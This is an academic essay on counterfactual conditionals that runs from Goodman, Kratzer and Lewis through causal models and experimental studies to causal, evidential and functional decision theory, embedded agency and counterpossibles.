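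Using every truth as a premise does not avoid the choice, as a larger-scale version of Parry's trick shows. For any possible world *v* where someone scratches the match, it is true that things are either exactly as they actually are or exactly as they are in *v*. Together with the scratching, this truth singles out *v*. Every such world therefore has its own maximal subset of truths consistent with the scratching, and the only true counterfactuals about the scratching are those whose consequents the scratching implies by itself.

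Kratzer concluded in *Partition and Revision* that the analysis works if the conversational context supplies the division of the facts. She thought the division should stay partly open because this gives counterfactuals "just the right amount of variability and vagueness". This openness may explain why the verdict changes when Harry is in the room, but it does not explain why, without Harry, people give up "unlit" along with "unscratched" and keep "dry".

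She later looked for constraints on how facts group together, and in *An Investigation of the Lumps of Thought* (1989) she connected counterfactual reasoning with a relation she called lumping. One truth lumps another if every part of the actual world that makes the first true also makes the second true. Anyone who keeps the first as a premise must then keep the second. But "unlit" does not obviously lump "unscratched", because the two are connected by the fact that scratching causes matches to light, and the definition of lumping does not mention causes.

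### Why premises and rankings come to the same thing

Lewis (1981) proved in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* that Kratzer's method and a ranking of worlds can always give the same verdicts. In the ranking built from a set of premises, world *j* is closer than world *k* if *j* makes true every premise that *k* does and at least one more.

With four separate premises, each of the three candidate worlds for the match keeps two. The lit world keeps "dry" and the law, the wet world keeps "unlit" and the law, and the dry, unlit world keeps "dry" and "unlit". None keeps everything that another keeps, so none is closer than another. Once "unlit" and "unscratched" have become one premise, the lit world is the closest, because it still keeps "dry" and the law, while the wet world keeps only the law and the dry, unlit world keeps only "dry".

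For the general proof with finitely many worlds, let *j* be any world where A is true, and let J be the set of premises true there. (If J is empty, Lewis leaves *j* out of the ranking.)

- If another A-world is closer than *j*, it makes true everything in J and more, so J is not maximal.
- If J is not maximal, some larger A-consistent set includes it, and any A-world where that larger set is true is closer than *j*.

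So J is maximal exactly when *j* is a closest A-world, and the two theories test the consequent in the same worlds. One can also derive premises from a ranking by taking, for each world *k*, the proposition true at only *k* and the worlds closer than *k*. These premises reproduce the original ranking.

A ranking that comes from premises may be partial, leaving some pairs of worlds uncompared, whereas Lewis's own theory compares every pair. Lewis argued that this difference matters little because, in the finite case, a counterfactual is true on a partial ranking if and only if it is true on every complete ranking that fills the gaps.

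Lewis's result means that choosing the background facts and choosing the ranking of worlds are formally the same task. "Formally, there is nothing to choose," he wrote, and he offered no opinion on whether the premises people find natural are grouped in the right way. A theorist who joins "unlit" to "unscratched" has made the same choice as one who ranks the lit world above the wet one, and both need a reason from outside the formal theory.

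### Causal models

Causal structure can supply that reason. A structural causal model, in the form developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, consists of variables and equations that say how each variable depends on its direct causes. For the match, the equation is

lit = scratched and dry and oxygen.

In the actual situation "dry" and "oxygen" are true and "scratched" is false, so "lit" is false. To find out what would have happened if someone had scratched the match, one intervenes on the model:

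1. Set "scratched" to true, replacing whatever equation determined it before.
2. Keep the values of "dry" and "oxygen", which scratching does not affect.
3. Recompute "lit", which becomes true.

In the model, lighting depends on dryness but not the reverse, so the intervention that scratches the match leaves it dry, even though one can still turn the equation around, as Goodman did with the law, and infer that a scratched match that failed to light was damp. When Harry is present, the model needs a further equation on which scratching makes the match wet, and the same procedure then implies that the match would not have lit. The procedure avoids backtracking because the intervention leaves the causes of the scratching unchanged.

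Pearl's method requires an antecedent that gives variables definite values. In 2012, the philosopher R. A. Briggs extended it to logically complex antecedents. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, proposed another extension and used it to define cotenability without counterfactuals. On their definition, the facts are the actual values of the variables. A fact is cotenable with A unless

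- it contributes to A's being false, meaning that A is consistent with some set of facts but not with that set plus this fact;
- it causally depends on a fact that does; or
- the context has made the possibility of its being different salient.

"Unscratched" contributes to the falsity of "the match was scratched", and "unlit" causally depends on "unscratched", so both are dropped from the background facts, while "dry" is kept. Parry's statement "not both scratched and unlit" can no longer serve as a background fact, because it is not the value of a variable. One cannot add a variable for it alongside "scratched" and "lit" either, because the variables must be logically independent.

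The obvious objection is that this moves the circle into the notion of causation. Lewis analysed causation through counterfactuals. Roughly, he held that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. If he was right, "scratching does not affect dryness" means something like "the match would still have been dry", which is what Goodman needed to establish. Goodman would not take causal force as a starting point.

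Defenders of causal models can reject Lewis's analysis and give up trying to reduce counterfactuals to something else. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2004 that counterexamples to Lewis's theory call for a notion of causal independence, and he thought the resulting circularity harmless. One reason to agree is that people can learn causal structure by experiment, without first deciding what the unscratched match would have done if scratched. They can scratch many dry matches and see that the matches light and that scratching does not wet them. They can also remove the oxygen and see that scratched matches stay dry but fail to light.

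The reply still relies on a causal assumption, because the experiment is good evidence only if nothing that leads the experimenter to scratch a match also affects whether it is damp. But it does answer the most damaging feature of Goodman's circle. His definition fitted "it would have lighted" and "it would have been damp" equally well, whereas experiments with other matches favour the first.

### What people hold fixed: the two-switches experiment

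Ciardelli and colleagues also tested which facts people keep when they make a supposition. They described a hallway light with a switch at each end. The light is on when both switches are up or both are down, and off otherwise. Both are currently up, so the light is on. Each participant judged one of five counterfactuals and a plainly false control sentence. The researchers collected answers from 2,299 native speakers of American English on an online labour platform and discarded 38 per cent of them, mostly because participants had misjudged the control, leaving 1,425.

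| Counterfactual (A and B are the two switches) | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A was down, the light would be off | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| If B was down, the light would be off | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| If A or B was down, the light would be off | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be off | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be on | 22% | 32% | 47% |

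The fourth row is a problem for closest-world theories. Any closest world where the switches are not both up is either a closest world where A is down or a closest world where B is down. If the light is off in all the closest worlds of both kinds, the fourth sentence must also be true, however one ranks the worlds. By Lewis's equivalence result, Kratzer's original theory makes the same prediction.

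According to the researchers, people who suppose that A is down keep B up, because B's position does not contribute to the falsity of the supposition. When people suppose that the switches are not both up, both positions are in question, so they keep neither and cannot tell whether the light would be on. The effect of sentence order fits this account. The control sentence was "If switch A and switch B were both down, the light would be off". Among participants who read the control sentence second, 80 per cent accepted the sentence about switch A alone, compared with 53 per cent of those who read the control sentence first. Some people who had just imagined both switches moving apparently no longer held B fixed.

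Ciardelli and colleagues add to the explanation that "or" introduces two separate suppositions and that the consequent must follow from each, because "A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" are true in the same circumstances. This rule has a well-known apparent counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from McKay and van Inwagen. It may be true that if Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis, but it does not follow that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis.

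Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Champollion, Ciardelli, and Zhang on de Morgan's law*, suspects a pragmatic effect. "A or B" draws attention to the switches one at a time, while "not both" draws attention to their joint position, so the wording may change the standard of closeness. He notes that it sounds odd to affirm the sentence with "or" and deny the one with "not both" together. Ciardelli and colleagues had already objected that if antecedents can shift this standard without restriction, the theory becomes untestable. That is a fair reason to require a rule for such shifts, but it does not show that they never happen.

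Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg (2022), in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, repeated the experiment with a story about twins who both sit on the left of a see-saw, and again found the drop for "not both". They also found a drop where the original explanation predicts none. People accepted "If Arthur was not on the left, the see-saw would be balanced" less often than "If Arthur was on the right, the see-saw would be balanced", though the two antecedents are equivalent in the story. When people chose the pictures that fitted the antecedent, 11 per cent of those who read "on the right" included the picture with both boys on the right, compared with about half of those who read "not on the left". Negation seems to encourage people to imagine the other boy moving too. Romoli and colleagues therefore keep the closest-world theory and propose that negation, like "or", can introduce several suppositions.

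They also report a 2019 experiment by Katrin Schulz in which switch A is up, switch B is down, and the electricity is off. Participants judged whether the light would still be off if the electricity was working and the switches were not both up. Keeping the switches in their actual, different positions makes the sentence true, yet 59 per cent called it false and 26 per cent called it true. This counts against a simple closest-world theory and also against Ciardelli and colleagues' definition, which holds the switches' positions fixed because they do not contribute to the falsity of the antecedent. Daniel Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* describes further wrong predictions of Ciardelli and colleagues' account and traces them to a general difficulty for theories based on interventions.

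A more recent experiment challenges all these accounts. McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, tested a rule that both Stalnaker and Lewis accept: if Q would be true if P were, and P would be true if Q were, then whatever would be true if P were would also be true if Q were. In one of their three scenarios, two switches, A and B, can each be up, in the middle or down, and the upper two positions lie in a shaded area. The light is on only if A is in the middle and B is in the shaded area. At present A is in the middle and B is down. Nearly everyone agreed that if B were in the shaded area, both switches would be, and the light would be on. By the rule, the light would then also be on if both switches were in the shaded area. But across the three scenarios, participants who accepted all the premises rejected the conclusion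 28 per cent of the time. Half of the 78 people in the analysis did so at least once, even counting only scenarios where they also judged the control sentences correctly.

Those who rejected it seem to have let switch A move to "up", although A already satisfied the antecedent. Kratzer's theory and the definition by Ciardelli and colleagues both keep A in the middle. McHugh proposes instead that people vary whatever part of the world the antecedent is about, let the laws determine what happens next, and keep the outcomes where the antecedent is true. On this proposal, A may move if "both switches are in the shaded area" is about each switch, but it stays put if the sentence is about only what currently makes it true or false, because B alone makes it false. This ambiguity could explain the split among participants. "The match was scratched" is less ambiguous in this way, since on either reading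 it is about the scratching and the match stays dry.

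## What an agent should hold fixed: decision theory and embedded agents

Anyone who makes a choice relies on counterfactuals. Someone deciding whether to scratch a match compares what would happen if she scratched it with what would happen if she didn't. She will do only one of these, so to consider the other she has to suppose something false and decide which facts to keep. If she kept the fact that the match stays unlit, she would conclude that scratching it was pointless and would leave it alone.

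### Expected utility with counterfactuals

Stalnaker proposed a way to build counterfactuals into decision theory in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. As Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024), sets it out, an agent should choose the act *a* with the highest value of

U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) · V(o).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. V(o) is how much the agent values *o*, and P(a □→ o) is her probability that *o* would result if she did *a*.

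The formula works only if there is always a fact about which outcome would result. Gallow imagines someone who charges $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose that, as Lewis held, neither "if you took the bet, you would win" nor "if you took the bet, you would lose" is true. Both then get probability zero, so taking the bet has a value of zero, the same as refusing it. Lewis avoided this absurd result by using the chances the outcomes would have under each act. James Joyce doubted that even the chances are always definite. It is unclear, for example, how likely your child would be to become a dentist if you had one more child than you ever actually have.

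### Newcomb's problem

The formula does not specify which facts the counterfactuals hold fixed, and the answer to a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 depends on that choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives the following version. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

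Suppose the agent holds the contents of box B fixed, and let *p* be her probability that it is full. Box B alone is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. So she should take both. Causal decision theorists reach this answer by holding fixed everything that the choice does not influence.

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended taking one box on a backtracking reading, on which a different choice would have meant a different past prediction. Gallow notes that many people can hear both this reading and the non-backtracking one as true. Suppose someone took both boxes and got $1,000. We can say that if she had taken one, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be rich. We can also say that she would have got nothing, because box B was already empty. On the backtracking reading, taking one box has an expected value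 of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

*Two-boxing is irrational* brings out an awkward consequence of the reading without backtracking. Before choosing, the agent considers "if I took one box, she would have predicted it" and "if I took both, she would have predicted it". If the prediction stays fixed, one of these must be false, even if the predictor never makes a mistake. Some theorists therefore separate causal from counterfactual dependence. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) follows Jean-Pierre Dupuy in holding that a prediction can be one that would have been different if the agent had chosen differently, even though the choice does not cause it. John Martin Fischer claimed that someone can accept this and still defend taking both boxes, but Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*,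 argued that Fischer's defence fails.

Evidential decision theory avoids the choice between readings by replacing the probability of a counterfactual, P(a □→ o), with the conditional probability P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given that the agent does *a*. For Newcomb's problem this again gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. But conditional probabilities also reflect correlations that give the agent no reason to act. In one standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refraining would be evidence that the agent does not have the lesion, so on the evidential theory an agent who enjoys smoking should refrain, even though refraining would not improve her health. Backtracking faces the same difficulty, because anyone who accepts "if I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" needs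 a reason to reject "if I had refrained, I would not have had the lesion".

People who take one box usually end up richer, but this does not settle the dispute. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) treats the agent's decision theory as a variable and calculates what she would earn if it were set to a different value. With the payoffs above, switching her from causal to evidential decision theory increases her average earnings if it raises the probability of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A causalist can accept this, because a switch made before the prediction can influence it, whereas the final choice cannot. Schwarz likewise accepts that rational agents may end up poorer in a version where both boxes are transparent. He argues that taking both guarantees the agent an extra $1,000, although most people who do so leave without the million.

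### Betting on the past and on the laws

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the distant past and the laws together determine what the agent will do. As Schwarz puts the problem in *Decision-making under determinism*, the agent controls neither, but cannot hold both fixed while varying her choice. Goodman's example of Jones in Carolina raises the same difficulty, since each fact about Jones is compatible with the antecedent but together they rule it out.

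Arif Ahmed turned this into an argument against causal decision theory. His *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) describes a choice between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

If P is held fixed, Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false. But under determinism, an agent who takes Bet 1 can be sure that P is false and loses $1, while an agent who takes Bet 2 can be sure that P is true and wins $1. Causal decision theory therefore favours a certain loss over a certain gain, and Ahmed concludes in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* that the case refutes it.

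Lewis's small miracles hold the past fixed and let the laws vary, though a causalist might do the reverse. Lewis's approach leads to trouble with a bet on the laws. In the version in Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), the agent raises her hand to endorse a deterministic theory of the laws, D, and keeps it down to deny D. She thinks D is probably true and wants to be right. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of D and, independently, thinks it 50 per cent likely that she will raise her hand.

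- If D is true and she will raise her hand (45 per cent), then raising it would make her right. Keeping it down would require a miracle, which would make D false, so her denial would be right as well.
- If D is true and she will keep her hand down (45 per cent), then raising it would require the miracle, and her endorsement would be wrong. Keeping it down would also make her wrong, because D would still be true.
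- If D is false (10 per cent), only keeping her hand down would make her right.

So raising her hand is 45 per cent likely to be right, and keeping it down is 55 per cent likely. This implies that she should deny a theory she is 90 per cent sure of, which is plainly bad advice.

Several causalists have replied by changing what stays fixed. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes a semantics on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if you had chosen differently. This fits the thought that people control neither. But no single world can combine the same deterministic laws and initial conditions with a different choice, so he cannot evaluate both claims at one ordinary closest world. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* instead ties the truth of certain counterfactuals to facts about the actual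 world, so that the causalist can bet sensibly on the laws. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats laws as a kind of predictor and rejects Elga's assumption that a causalist must handle both of his problems by subjunctive supposition from the same starting beliefs.

### Causal or counterfactual decision theory?

Brian Hedden argued in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) that it is better to evaluate an act by what would happen if it were performed than by what it causes. In one of his examples, you want a window broken, and somebody else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the breaking, but the window will break anyway, so throwing is a waste of effort.

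Gallow agrees that you should not throw but denies that causal decision theory implies that you should. He distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. Your throw would cause the window to break, and you could fairly be blamed, but you have no influence over *whether* it breaks. Gallow argues that causal decision theory has always been about influence, and that all its founders either used counterfactuals or accepted a version of the theory that did. If he is right, much of the dispute is about which theory should be called "causal decision theory".

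Causal decision theorists need counterfactuals that, in Gallow's words, hold fixed "everything except your choice and things causally influenced by your choice". But Lewis explained causal dependence through counterfactuals, so anyone who used both accounts as definitions would face Goodman's circularity again. Brian Skyrms avoided this by starting with the factors outside the agent's influence and using them to specify which counterfactuals he meant.

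### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own program faces a more basic difficulty, because it may be able to work out what it will do before it compares its options. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such agents with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI stands outside its environment, sends actions in and receives observations back, so it can treat the environment as a function of its actions. An embedded agent is part of its environment, so its action is one more fact about the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI's alleged failures as an embedded agent do occur, focusing on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

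Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money, and the program for its universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent knows both its own program and the universe's. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

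We would expect the agent to take the $10. But consider the sentence Q: "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of Q. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of Q is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because a material conditional with a false antecedent is always true.
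3. So if Q is provable, Q is true. The agent can prove this too, since it knows its own program.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, shows that if a system can prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true", it can prove Q itself.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of Q and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. It takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". Their discussion does not mention Goodman, but the problem resembles the one with his first failed criterion, which allowed the negated antecedent among the background facts, so that anything followed. Once "the agent does not take $10" is available as a premise, "it takes $10" implies a payoff of $0 as easily as one of $10. Unlike a bad counterfactual about a match, which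 does not affect the match, the agent's conditional leads it to act in a way that makes the antecedent false.

The version of the chapter published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains why simple repairs do not remove the problem. An agent that looks for short proofs first will take the $10 here, but in a universe that is harder to predict, the spurious proof may be the shortest. If the agent is uncertain about its hardware, it can treat the other action as possible, but the consequences it imagines may still not be sensible. For example, it might always turn left because it expects that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that other things would then go wrong too. Making the agent occasionally try each action at moments it cannot predict gives it real evidence, but an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the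 same action taken regularly. For example, an employer who can read a security guard's program might overlook a single random theft but would never hire a guard who steals as a matter of policy.

A causal intervention would give the right answer in the simple case, because replacing the agent's output with "$10" and leaving the universe's program alone makes the payoff $10. However, the intervention requires deciding which part of the world is the agent's output. A person who writes down the problem has already separated the agent from its surroundings, but the agent has to find that boundary from inside the world. If the universe also contains a copy of the agent, or a predictor running its program, it is not obvious whether the intervention should change those too.

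### When the antecedent is impossible

A deterministic program with a given input has only one possible output, just as 6288 + 1048 can only be 7336. A counterfactual that begins "If my program had given another output" may therefore be a counterpossible, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent. The antecedent is possible if the speaker means that the machine malfunctioned or ran a different program, but impossible if the speaker means that this same program gave a different output for the same input.

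Stalnaker and Lewis both count every counterpossible as true, Stalnaker because the selected world is the absurd one where everything is true, and Lewis because there are no antecedent-worlds. This makes the expected-utility formula useless for comparing acts when one of them is impossible. Suppose an agent is certain that its program outputs "take $10". Then "if it had output 'take $5', it would get $0" is true, and it is equally true that it would get $5 and that it would get $10. Each outcome has probability 1, so the expected utility of taking $5, which the agent cannot do, is 0 + 5 + 10 = $15, more than the $10 it is about to take.

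Many people take such results as a reason to reject the standard theories. Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, discusses Daniel Nolan's example about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared" seems false, but Williamson argues that it is true. Suppose the truth of A □→ C depends only on which possible worlds make A true and which of those make C true. If A is impossible, no possible world makes it true, so all counterpossibles have the same truth value. Since "if A were so, A would be so" is surely true, they are all true.

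Williamson attributes the contrary impression to a fallible rule of thumb. People treat "if A, then C" and "if A, then not C" as incompatible, which they are when A is possible. Because people accept that the children would not have cared, they reject the claim that the children would have cared. He also points out that a true sentence need not be useful. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on his view, but nobody could have used it to shorten the proof of the theorem, because they would first have needed a way to know it was true.

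This is a strong defence of the standard semantics, but it leaves the agent without a way to compare its options. The main alternative adds impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that some counterpossibles can be false. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, associates this approach with Nolan, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, and Boris Kment. But to say which counterpossibles are false, one has to rank the impossible worlds, and so decide which truths of logic and mathematics to keep.

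### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their theory needs counterpossibles. In functional decision theory, the agent asks what would happen if the mathematical function she computes in deciding had a different output, rather than what would happen if she performed a different physical act. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. In the same way, an accurate predictor's model of the agent gives the same answer as the agent.

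In Newcomb's problem, the agent supposes that her decision function outputs "one box". Both her act and the predictor's model of it change, so her expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes. In the lesion case, the lesion does not compute her decision, so she holds her health fixed and smokes. The theory thus offers a reason to treat the predictor and the lesion differently, which backtracking did not.

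Yudkowsky and Soares calculate these results with the same kind of intervention as in a causal model, but they intervene on a variable for the function's output. The model therefore needs arrows showing what else would change if that output changed. They first consider an operator that would update the agent's beliefs on any logical sentence, true or false, but admit that it is not clear how to define one. Instead they assume that somebody supplies the arrows. They call inferring this structure from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

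A small sum shows why this is hard. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337. We may want to keep the fact that 6288 + 1047 is 7335 and the rule that adding one to either number raises the total by one, but together they give 7336, so we can't keep both. With the match, we could use causal structure to justify keeping "dry" and giving up "unlit", but no experiment can vary one truth of arithmetic while leaving the others alone. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog presses this objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), asking what could settle whether other mathematical functions would also be different if one had an output that it cannot have. The answer may seem clear for an exact copy of the agent, but not for her brother, or for two successive versions of the language model Claude. William MacAskill raises related objections in *A Critique of Functional Decision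 Theory*, and also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. A calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer may be doing different sums, or the same sums in a different notation.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians already reason about what follows if an unproved conjecture is false. But those mathematicians are reasoning under uncertainty, which is closer to using an indicative conditional than a counterfactual. Their example gives no guidance to an agent who already knows what her function outputs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) concedes that the theory needs counterpossibles that are not all trivially true, and some notion of similarity for evaluating them.

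A 2026 proposal, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, tries to do without counterpossibles. The agent first works out what causal decision theory favours and treats that as the default. She then looks for processes whose outputs match her decisions, perhaps after relabelling, as with the two calculators. She can compare their code, test them on many inputs, or check a predictor's record with randomised trials. She acts on a match if doing so has a higher expected value than the default, allowing for the probability that the match is not real. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her, but both boxes if it only checks for a gene that most two-boxers carry, because no test would show the gene changing with her decision.

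This replaces a question about impossible worlds with one that evidence can help answer, just as experiments with other matches help show what this match would have done. But tests can show only that two processes agree on the decisions they actually make. To conclude that the other process *would* have agreed with a decision she does not make, the agent still has to hold their agreement fixed. The proposal also limits how far she may reason from a decision she will not make, so that she stops before reaching a contradiction. An acknowledged weakness of the proposal is that a predictor could defeat this method by rewarding her for choosing her second-best option.
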